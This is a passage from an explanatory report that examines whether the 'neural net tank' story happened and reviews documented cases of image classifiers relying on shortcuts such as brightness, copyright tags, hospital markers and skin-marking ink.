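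| Pictures | a field with and without tanks | aerial photographs of tanks and other scenes | a forest with and without camouflaged tanks | aerial photographs of tanks and of background |
| Classifier | a trained "random net" | units designed from statistics | a perceptron | a simulation of Conflex |
| Difference in light | sun or cloud | none that Branwen could see | film development | none reported |
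| Did it rely on light? | Fredkin's guess | no sign of it | yes, according to Minsky | no sign of it |
| Known record from the time | none | the 1964 paper and the 1962 report | none | the report itself |

Both accounts in which brightness misleads the network are recollections from about fifty years later, and the mistake does not appear in the two accounts that survive in documents from the time.

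### How much a missing source proves

Failing to find something is evidence against it only to the extent that the search would have found it. Suppose that someone considers it equally likely that the tank failure did or didn't happen. If a search would find the source of a true story 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

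If the search would succeed only 20% of the time, because most of the papers are secret or hard to find, a failed search lowers the probability only to about 44%. These percentages are illustrative, but the effect of a failed search depends heavily on where the records would be.

Branwen mostly searched online, using search engines, digitised books and discussion sites. Such a search would easily miss the kind of file O'Connor used. According to O'Connor, nobody had published a record of the intelligence agencies' evaluation of the Mark I until his own article, more than fifty years later. Searching the scanned text is also unreliable. In one place in the machine-read copy of the CIA report, "Perceptron" appears as "PIRCUTRON", and censors have removed most names of people and companies.

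Secrecy doesn't explain everything, however. Brew heard a form of the story as early as 1984, so if it began with a classified failure, somebody who knew about that failure must have talked. Yet no one seems to have passed on the name of a laboratory, even after the files became public. Secrecy was also incomplete. Kanal could say in print in 1991 that the Army had classified his tank reports, and the March 1963 briefings on the perceptron were unclassified. Fredkin's meeting seems to have been open enough for a member of the audience to criticise the speaker. A classified failure is possible, but it would probably have left more traces than have turned up.

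### How likely each claim is

The story is very unlikely to have happened as people usually tell it, with a perfect score on held-out photographs, a failure on the army's new ones and a late discovery about the weather. No account from the 1960s contains that sequence. Even Fredkin and Minsky, who both placed the mistake in real research, leave out the failed second test. The documented projects had mediocre results or, as Kanal remembered, good ones.

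A more modest failure in the 1960s is plausible, perhaps more likely than not. Several groups were training machines on small collections of military photographs, and at least one of them complained that companies chose pictures to suit their devices. If Fredkin remembered the two pictures correctly, and the network received their brightness unaltered, it may well have used the difference in brightness. Minsky says outright that a network did this. But no record from the time shows that anyone checked whether one had, so the claim rests on general plausibility and two late recollections.

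Fredkin's remark is the best candidate for the origin of the story. It includes the tanks, the same scene photographed twice, the sun and the cloud, and the suggestion that the network had learned only brightness. It also predates every known telling, if his memory of the date is right. It is therefore moderately likely to be the source, but the only evidence for this is his own word, and Minsky's version could come from a separate incident. Branwen's further claim, that the speaker was describing Philco's work, is much weaker, because Fredkin's description of both the network and the pictures points to a different project.

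## Whether a network could have learned the weather

Nobody has found a record of a network that learned the weather instead of the tanks, but such a failure is easy to produce. In the simplest version, the network classifies each photograph only by its average brightness.

### A rule that measures only brightness

Suppose that the sunny photographs, which are the ones with tanks, have an average brightness of 140 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the cloudy ones average 90. In each group, the brightness of the photographs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A classifier that labels a photograph "tank" whenever its mean brightness is above 115 would misclassify only those at least 2.5 standard deviations from their group's average, on the wrong side, which is about 0.6% of photographs. It would have a 54% chance of making no mistakes on 100 held-out photographs.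 On new photographs, half of them with tanks, its accuracy would fall to 50% if the weather were unrelated to the presence of tanks.

A perceptron can compute this rule exactly. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If each of the Mark I perceptron's 400 sensors has a weight of 1, the total is 400 times the mean brightness, and a threshold of 400 × 115 = 46,000 gives the rule.

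Training also pushes the weights in this direction. When a perceptron misses a tank, the standard procedure adds the picture's pixel values to the weights, and when it detects a tank that isn't there, the procedure subtracts them. One correction of each kind raises the weights by 50 on average, because the sunny pictures are that much brighter. A tank changes only the pixels it covers, and these differ from one photograph to the next. The trained weights wouldn't be exactly equal, because they would keep traces of particular photographs, but the perceptron would respond strongly to overall brightness.

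The perfect held-out score in the story requires a large difference in brightness. In the table, the standard deviation stays at 10 and the threshold is halfway between the two averages.

| Difference between the averages | Errors on held-out photographs | Chance of a perfect score on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6% | 54% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 30 | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 16% | almost none |

Real photographs might not differ so much in average brightness, because photographers usually let in more light on a dull day. Sunny pictures would still have harder shadows, but a rule based on shadows has to use the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels instead of their total.

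### What an edge filter removes

The Philco researchers used a filter called a Laplacian, which responds to edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, use a common version that adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

output = above + below + left + right − 4 × centre

The filter gives each of the four neighbours a weight of 1 and the centre a weight of −4, so the weights sum to zero. If the centre and three of its neighbours have a brightness of 100 and the fourth neighbour has 60, the output is 360 − 400 = −40. Adding 50 to every pixel gives 560 − 600, which is still −40, but halving every value, which halves the contrast, gives −20. The filter also removes a gradual change across the picture. With 100 on the left, 120 on the right and 110 everywhere else, the output is zero. The 1962 Philco report, quoted in *The Neural Net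 Tank Urban Legend*, mentions that the filter removes both absolute brightness and slow changes across the picture.

In Minsky's version, one roll of film came out darker than the other. If every pixel was darker by the same amount, the filter would remove the difference. If every value on the darker roll was a fifth lower, the filter's output would also be a fifth smaller, and a network could still use that difference unless the researchers rescaled each picture.

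The filter helps less with Dreyfus's version, in which the network learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them. Suppose sunlit ground has a brightness of 140 and the shadow beside it 70. Along the border, the filter gives −70 on the sunlit side and +70 on the shaded side. Under cloud, the ground is evenly bright, so the output is zero.

A perceptron with equal weights would get roughly the same total in any weather, because the two values at the border cancel when added. But Philco turned its photographs into pure black and white. If a picture has a white dot wherever the filter's output is large, whether positive or negative, the dots don't cancel, and the same perceptron would count edges. A sunny wood has more edges, so this kind of preprocessing would remove a shortcut based on brightness but make one based on shadows easier to use.

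Branwen doubts that Philco's system could have relied on overall brightness after this step, and the arithmetic supports that doubt. But only the photographs themselves could have kept the system from relying on shadows, and Branwen thinks their lighting was similar throughout.

### Dark animals and light vehicles

Clark and colleagues tested convolutional networks, a recent kind that includes Inception, on a problem very close to the one in the story. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and gave them all the same distribution of lightness. In one version, they then darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter, so that lightness was unrelated to the label. They trained networks on each version.

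The scores below are the percentage chance that a network ranks a random animal and a random vehicle in the correct order, so guessing scores 50.

| Lightness in the training photographs | Test: linked to the label | Test: unrelated to the label | Test: the same for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the label | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Unrelated to the label | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| The same for all | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

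The networks in the first row had learned to recognise animals and vehicles, since they scored 87.0 when lightness gave no clue. Yet they did far worse when it was misleading. A simple model reproduces their scores. Suppose that a network always goes by lightness when two pictures differ in it, and uses the objects only when they don't, in which case it is right 87% of the time. When lightness is linked to the label, a quarter of the animal and vehicle pairs are equally light, so the score should be

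0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 87 ≈ 96.8.

When lightness is unrelated to the label, three eighths of the pairs are equally light and lightness gives the right order for half of the rest:

0.375 × 87 + 0.625 × 50 ≈ 63.9.

Both results are within half a point of the measured scores, so the networks behaved as if they used the object only when lightness gave no clue. Learning the objects could help them in training, because lightness gave no clue in half of the photographs. In the tank story, lightness gives a clue in every photograph, so learning what a tank looks like would help a network even less.

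### Whether networks prefer simple cues

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how reliably a shortcut predicted the label. They laid one of ten textures over small photographs from ten classes, then tested networks on pictures in which the texture belonged to one class and the object to another. When the texture had matched the label in training only as often as chance, the networks named the object in 30.5% of these test pictures and the texture's class in 6.8%. When it had matched in 75% of the training pictures, the figures were 8.8% and 74.7%. When it had matched in all of them, the networks always chose the texture's class.

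These networks weren't good at recognising the objects, so a texture that indicated the right object three times out of four was a better guide than anything else they had learned. Preferring it was reasonable on the training data, which makes the result weaker evidence of a bias towards simple cues than it looks.

Colour has a similar advantage over shape. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) divides handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, with 90% of the first class coloured red and 90% of the second green. Colour accounts for 25.43% of the variation in pixel values, and the paper argues that networks first learn the features that vary most. In an experiment on coloured digits in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a two-layer network matched the shortcut labels better than the true ones only early in training,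 and later it partly learned the digits. Something similar seems to happen with scientific images. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) reports that networks relied most on colour and other simple cues for the training examples they found easy.

People also start with simple rules. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 participants learned to sort pictures of bugs that differed in body pattern, antennae and wings. A rule based on a single feature worked for six of the eight kinds of bug, and the other two were exceptions. Both the participants and small networks were biased towards this rule. Learners were more likely to add the exceptions to it if these became more frequent during training. The photographs in the tank story contain no exceptions, so a learner would have no reason to go beyond the first rule that works.

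In the tank story, weather and tanks predict the label equally well. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) examined this case in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separating how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They gave networks two features that each matched the label 90% of the time, but made one larger in scale. Networks with nonlinear units relied more on the larger feature, and deeper networks did so more strongly. When the difference in scale was big enough, the networks relied more on the larger feature even if it was less reliable.

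A standard image network, ResNet-18, also favoured whichever shape covered more pixels in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. A change in the weather affects nearly every pixel in a photograph, while a partly hidden tank may cover very few, so the weather should have a large advantage.

Hermann and colleagues also found almost no such bias in linear models, which include the perceptron. The perceptron in the tank story could still have had it. Their models had 3,200 training examples with 100 input numbers each, and both features sometimes indicated the wrong label, so the data largely determined the best weights. A perceptron with 400 sensors and 100 photographs can fit the labels in many different ways, and the training procedure determines which one it learns. As in the husky classifier, the procedure favours a difference that covers much of the picture.

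### Branwen's case for modern networks

Branwen thinks a network could still learn only brightness, but was much less likely to do so in 2017 than in the 1960s. A network trained and checked in the usual way would be "highly unlikely" to fail like this and still reach users. The argument relies on several common practices, some of which protect against this failure better than others.

Researchers usually normalise pixel values before training. If they subtract each photograph's own mean, photographs with averages of 140 and 90 both end up with an average of zero, which removes the difference in overall brightness. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) does this with small patches of medical images, and also divides by each patch's standard deviation, so that a network can't separate blood vessels from background by intensity alone.

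But researchers often normalise with averages over the whole dataset instead. Suppose the overall mean is 115 and the standard deviation of all pixels is 60. The sunny photographs then average (140 − 115)/60 = 0.42 and the cloudy ones −0.42, while the standard deviation within each group falls from 10 to 0.17. The groups are still five within-group standard deviations apart, and a threshold at zero makes the same 0.6% of errors. Normalising each photograph separately removes the difference in average brightness, but it leaves the shadows, as the Laplacian does.

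Altered copies of the training pictures can also weaken a brightness rule. Randomly brightening or darkening each copy with a standard deviation of 20 raises the rule's error rate on the copies from 0.6% to 13%, and a standard deviation of 50 raises it to 31%. The network then has to use something else to classify the pictures the rule gets wrong, though brightness still helps with the rest. Cropping and shifting the pictures do little to remove signs of the weather. Mirror images could help in Whitby's version, where the network used the angle of the shadows, because a mirrored morning picture can look like an afternoon one.

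Branwen also argues that convolutional networks are built to detect edges and shapes. But a trained filter's weights, unlike a Laplacian's, don't have to sum to zero, so the filter can pass brightness on to later layers. Lightness still came first in the convolutional networks that Clark and colleagues used.

Researchers disagree about how much, if at all, such networks favour shape. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks named the texture's class more often than the shape's, and people did the opposite. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the conclusion that networks favour texture, partly because the textures also included colours and pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*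 (2026) criticises the usual score, which is the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%. According to *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), these tests measure which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, not how much it normally depends on each.

The tank story depends on whether a network relies more on the tank or the cloudy sky when a photograph contains both. But the networks in this debate were trained on ordinary photographs of many objects, where no single cue separates all the classes, so neither side's results settle what a network would learn from the army's pictures.

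A stronger argument comes from pretraining. The usual pretraining task is to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and weather is almost useless for it. Even if half of the classes appeared only in sunshine and half only under cloud, knowing the weather would raise the accuracy of a guess from just 0.1% to 0.2%. The network therefore has to learn about objects, and Branwen expects it to keep using that knowledge during further training on a few hundred pictures of tanks.

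The husky classifier relied on the pale ground even though it used pretrained features, but those features came from an early layer that detects little more than edges and colours. Park and colleagues ran a better test, in which they trained only a simple classifier on features from six pretrained networks and, for comparison, on raw pixels. The table gives the averages.

| Texture matches the label in training | Right when texture still matches | Names the object when they conflict | Names the texture's class when they conflict |
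|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Pretraining helped considerably when a quarter of the training pictures contradicted the texture. The classifiers named the object in 44.9% of the conflicting pictures, compared with 8.8% for the networks that Park and colleagues trained from scratch. Without contradicting pictures, most of this benefit disappeared. The raw pixels lower the average, but even if they produced no correct answers, the pretrained networks alone would average only about 13%.

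Further training of the whole network can also overwrite what it learned before. Park and colleagues first trained networks on pictures with unreliable textures, then on pictures with perfectly reliable ones. The share of conflicting pictures in which the networks named the object fell from 30.5% to 4.7% after one pass through the second set, and to zero after 48 passes. The networks were fairly small, and the first stage was much less varied than the usual pretraining, so larger pretrained networks may retain what they learned for longer. However, Hermann and colleagues found that the background still influenced pretrained networks when they learned to classify waterbirds and landbirds.

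Branwen expects visual checks to catch whatever training doesn't prevent. One such check is to look at the network's filters, which would resemble random noise if the network had learned only brightness. But this check conflicts with the argument from pretraining. If researchers keep the early layers of a pretrained network unchanged, as they often do, the filters will look like normal edge detectors whatever the final layer has learned.

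Heat maps are another way to check what a network has learned. Branwen cites a 2017 demonstration by Henderson and Rothe, in which covering a tank's treads in a picture affected a standard network's output, while covering the sky hardly changed it. That network seems to have learned something about tanks, but nobody had trained it on photographs in which the weather indicated whether a tank was present.

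Clark and colleagues made this comparison with networks that had and hadn't learned a shortcut. Four of the five heat-map methods they tested gave lightness more importance in lighter pictures, no matter how the network had been trained. Only Deconvolution responded differently when the network had learned to rely on lightness. In a second experiment, they put a watermark either on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, which made it predict the label, or on half of each. Whether the watermark predicted the label explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked it. All the methods marked it more strongly when it did, but the difference was too small to help someone who has only one network to inspect.

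A more reliable check is to have the network locate the tank, which an army would probably want anyway. A network that measures only the average brightness of the whole picture can't do this. Researchers can also train the network from the start to mark the tank's pixels. Pixels inside and outside the tank then come from the same photograph, taken in the same weather, so the network can't use the weather to distinguish them. However, somebody has to outline the tank in every training photograph, while a yes-or-no classifier needs only one label per photograph.

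## Documented cases of classifiers that used a shortcut

The closest documented match to the tank story involves insects. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, described it in a remark quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. His group worked on programs that identify insects and other arthropods from photographs. Ecologists use counts of these animals to assess how well an ecosystem is functioning (Larios, Deng and colleagues, 2011, *Boosted Evidence Trees for Object Recognition with Applications to Arthropod Biodiversity Studies*).

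Student workers on one of Dietterich's projects photographed 54 classes of insects, which were stored in vials of alcohol in boxes sorted by class. They photographed one box, and so one class, at a time, and the bubbles that formed in the alcohol looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heat map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich wrote that he had made "the oldest mistake in the book", even if the original story was apocryphal.

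A held-out test couldn't reveal the fault because the held-out photographs came from the same sessions as the training photographs. If the classifier used only the bubbles, its accuracy on specimens photographed in random order would have fallen to about 1 in 54 (1.9%). Dietterich reports no such test, so the evidence is a heat map and his recollection, but he is describing his own mistake, unlike anyone who tells the tank story.

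His advice is to randomise even if you don't know what you are controlling for. If the students had drawn vials at random from all the boxes, each day's photographs would have contained roughly the same mix of classes, and the bubbles, lamp and camera angle would not have helped predict the class.

### Horses with a copyright tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a similar fault in classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. The organisers had gathered the photographs automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the competition's participants noticed the tags for many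 years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a pretrained deep network with an older type of classifier, the Fisher vector classifier, which summarises the edge patterns in a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The scores below are average precision on test photographs from the same collection. A score of 100 means that the classifier ranks every picture with the object above every picture without it.

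| | Horses | Average of all 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector classifier | 80.5 | 60.0 |
| Deep network | 81.6 | 72.1 |

The Fisher vector classifier was much worse than the deep network overall but almost as good on horses. Heat maps showed that this was because it relied mainly on the tag in many horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network.

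The paper says that the Fisher vector classifier "overfitted" the collection. But the classifier did well on held-out photographs, so by this report's definitions the fault was sampling bias.

Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't test the classifiers on photographs from another source. The horse classifier would probably fail only some of the time in the real world, although *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* predicts that such classifiers "will certainly fail" there. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and the classifier often recognised those by the rider or the hurdles. It would probably miss many horses standing in fields, but could still find some at other riding events.

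The deep network used a different shortcut, which came from how the researchers prepared the training pictures rather than from the photographers. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as evidence for an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only when a program sorted the heat maps into groups.

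### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured the drop in performance on independent data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and possible cases there were also more likely to be labelled as pneumonia.

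The researchers scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

It also scored only 0.805 on the held-out Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. It could score higher on the combined set because the hospital itself helps to predict pneumonia there. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in that set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the other X-rays. Consider a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and ignores the lungs. It is right whenever the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray from the NIH, and right half of the time when both come from the same hospital. Its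 AUC is therefore

0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86,

which agrees with the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues calculated.

The researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, but most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital. A network could also distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards without error. The researchers then found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed.

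The score of 0.931 was misleading, so the fall to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't mean that the network was worse at reading lungs there. It did at least as well in Indiana as within either of the hospitals it was trained on, and better than networks trained on only one of them, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana.

A further experiment suggests that the shortcut can also do damage. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied between sets.

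| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the lowest held-out score had the highest score on the Indiana data. The differences between the scores there are uncertain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the scores of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. Still, the networks trained on the four unbalanced sets all scored lower there than the one trained on the balanced set.

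Researchers later tried to remove such shortcuts during training. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier trained so that its answers wouldn't depend on whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. It did better at outside hospitals than a standard classifier. But this method requires someone to identify the confound and record it for each training image.

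### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In 2020, many researchers training networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays combined one source that contained only patients with the disease and another that contained only people without it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that any difference between the sources then matches the diagnosis perfectly. The weather matches the label in the same way in the tank story.

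The researchers built a classifier like the published ones to see what it would learn. Its 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from an online collection, taken mostly from figures in papers and from websites. Those without COVID-19 came from the same NIH archive that Zech and colleagues had used. The classifier did very well on held-out X-rays, but lost half of its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. When the researchers trained a classifier on the Spanish X-rays and tested it on the first set of X-rays, its performance also fell sharply. The Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19 also came from separate archives, which covered different hospitals and periods.

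Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to test whether such features affected the classifier's output. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose by a factor of about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image raised the odds about 700-fold. Swapping or inserting random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect.

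They also considered explanations for the drop other than a shortcut. One possibility was that X-rays in published papers show unusually clear signs of the disease, while some Spanish patients who tested positive had healthy-looking lungs. But the drop remained when they counted only the Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Simpler classifiers didn't do better at the new hospitals either.

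The half that remained may not have come entirely from the lungs either. A network can recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-rays at any hospital, and if either is related to COVID-19 in both collections, using it will raise the score on both. The independent test would not reveal this shortcut, just as a second set of tank photographs would not if the photographers followed the same schedule. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their classifier's performance.

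The main networks in both X-ray studies used shortcuts even though they had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, which Branwen expects to protect a classifier against this kind of failure.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically usable models a year into the COVID-19 pandemic. It names shortcut learning as a major reason and warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily help, though better data collection may. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, a COVID-19 classifier could use the same shortcut. Differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists had assembled,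 but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts that the networks weren't designed to detect.

### Ink and rulers beside moles

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the purple ink that doctors use to mark the skin affects the results of a commercial classifier for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 moles and melanomas. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) reports that the ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores, so it mistook significantly more harmless moles for melanomas.

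Rulers may have had a similar effect on another skin cancer classifier, developed by Esteva and colleagues. According to a press account quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the classifier was more likely to call a growth malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Dermatologists tend to measure only the growths that worry them.

Branwen doubts that either case shows a fault. If doctors mark or measure suspicious growths in everyday practice as well as in the training pictures, the ink and the ruler are evidence of cancer, and a classifier that uses them may be more accurate. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a study of another skin classifier, similarly suggests that doctors may be more likely to outline thick melanomas than thin ones.

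Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 growths, of which 100 are melanomas, and its doctors ink 60 of the melanomas and 180 of the 900 harmless moles. An inked growth then has a 25% chance (60 in 240) of being a melanoma, and one without ink has about a 5% chance, so ink is useful evidence for a classifier there. At a second clinic with the same share of melanomas, nurses ink every growth before photographing it. An inked growth there has only a 10% chance of being a melanoma, but a classifier trained at the first clinic will still treat the chance as 25% and raise too many false alarms.

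As in the second clinic, the ink in the test by Winkler and colleagues did not reflect a doctor's suspicion, because they compared pictures with and without ink. The test shows that the classifier responds to ink, but not whether this makes it less accurate in practice. Branwen suggests using the classifier in several hospitals and following every patient until the diagnosis is certain.

Even an accurate result from such a trial could be misleading. If a doctor inks a mole because it looks suspicious and then asks the classifier for a second opinion, its score will partly reflect her own suspicion. DeGrave made a related point in Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*. A system might infer that a patient is old and therefore more likely to have COVID-19, which is "not wrong per se", but a doctor would expect the result to reflect what the disease has done to the lungs.

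Zech and colleagues mention a clearer example, the chest drains that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A drain in an X-ray is good evidence of a collapsed lung at any hospital, but a patient who already has one doesn't need a classifier to find the problem. A classifier that relies on drains could score well at many hospitals and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Newer and everyday classifiers

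The cases with a measured loss date from 2018 to 2020. Comparable measurements seem to be scarce for current vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Some reports describe shortcuts in other classifiers but give no figures for the loss.

iNaturalist, a website where people upload photographs of wildlife, has a widely used program that suggests which species a photograph shows. In the forum discussion *Insect plant associations undermining computer vision recommendations*, a user explains that many photographs of popular insects are blurred or distant phone pictures, which people can still identify because the insects are distinctive. The program may then learn that a tiny orange blur on a plant is probably an insect that lives on milkweed, which could mislead it when another orange insect lands on the same plant. But many insects do live on particular plants, so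 the plant is also real evidence, as water is for waterbirds. Without a test on insects photographed away from their usual plants, it is unclear how much the program relies on the plant.

*When data is messy* (AI Weirdness, 2020) describes a network, trained at the University of Tübingen, that recognised the tench, a fish. When the researchers marked the pixels most important for its decision, they found human fingers against a green background, because most of the training pictures showed anglers holding up their catch. The fingers would probably still help with photographs of other anglers' catches, but not with a tench in a river.

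### How common and how serious the problem is

Branwen accepts that a biased dataset can produce a useless classifier, but writes that this doesn't seem to be "a particularly serious or common problem". He argues that if it were, people should be able to name many systems that failed completely in use, instead of repeating a story about tanks.

The best evidence for this view comes from studies of classifiers that were not chosen because they had failed. Branwen cites a 2011 comparison in which Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. A car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36%, but no classifier's score fell close to zero. Several later studies found smaller losses, and classifiers that did better on held-out photographs usually did better on new ones too. People wrote about the cases in this section because something had gone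 wrong, so these cases are a poorer guide to how often classifiers use shortcuts.

None of these classifiers is documented to have failed completely in use. Dietterich's group used a heat map to discover that its classifier relied on bubbles, and Lapuschkin and colleagues were examining a benchmark. The melanoma classifier was a commercial product, but whether it caused harm in practice is disputed.

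The strongest evidence against Branwen is the work on COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues cite six publications that combined data in the same flawed way, so the practice was common in the field at the time. Branwen also lists a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs taken on fishing boats. A pretrained network solved the task almost at once but failed on the competition's own validation photographs, because it had used the boat to predict the kind of fish.

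A lack of known failures is also weak evidence that shortcuts are rare when ordinary tests can't detect them. The horse tags went unnoticed for almost a decade in a collection that many research groups used. Without tests on a random sample of classifiers in use, we don't know how common the problem is. It is probably much more common when each class's examples come from a different source, as in the COVID-19 research, than in large collections where every source contributes to every class.

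Whether the problem is serious depends partly on what counts as a failure. The table compares the collapse in performance described in the tank story with measured losses, including that of a text classifier Ribeiro and colleagues trained on newsgroup posts. The last column gives the share of each classifier's advantage over guessing that remained on independent data.

| Classifier | Held-out score | Independent score | Advantage that remained |
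|---|---|---|---|
| Tank story | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, newsgroup posts | 94.0% | 57.3% | 17% |
| Zech and colleagues, rates of 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 35% |
| Zech and colleagues, original data | 0.931 | 0.815 | 73% |
| Zech and colleagues, equal rates | 0.739 | 0.732 | 97% |

The measured losses in performance are partial, including the loss of about half that DeGrave and colleagues report. The text classifier came closest to guessing. Dietterich's insect classifier might have fallen to that level, but nobody measured it. In most real collections, the confound doesn't match the label perfectly, so learning about the subject as well can improve the classifier's accuracy in training. The confound did match perfectly in the COVID-19 classifier's data, but the classifier apparently still learned something about lungs.

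A partial loss of performance can still make a medical classifier useless for its purpose. Zech and colleagues set the threshold for each test so that their network would catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. The network then raised a false alarm for 29% of patients without pneumonia on the combined held-out X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, and for 77% on those from Indiana. Its AUC in Indiana was still 0.815, far better than guessing, but a hospital that bought it based on the 29% figure would get more than twice as many false alarms as it expected. This case would not meet Branwen's test, which requires a deployed system that became entirely useless.

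Branwen also argues that the problem tends to correct itself, because each mistake a system makes in use can become a new training example. This works if somebody notices the mistake and records the right answer. An iNaturalist user can correct a wrong suggestion the same day. A hospital that misses a patient's pneumonia and sends them home may never find out, and if the patient is later treated elsewhere, the corrected diagnosis will be in another hospital's records.

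## Why both stories are retold and whether they should be taught

People still tell the stories about huskies and tanks, although teachers who want to illustrate shortcuts can now use examples involving insects, horses and chest X-rays. Some people leave out facts that would change what a listener concludes, such as that the researchers built the husky classifier to fail or that nobody has found a source for the tank story.

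### How the husky classifier became an accident

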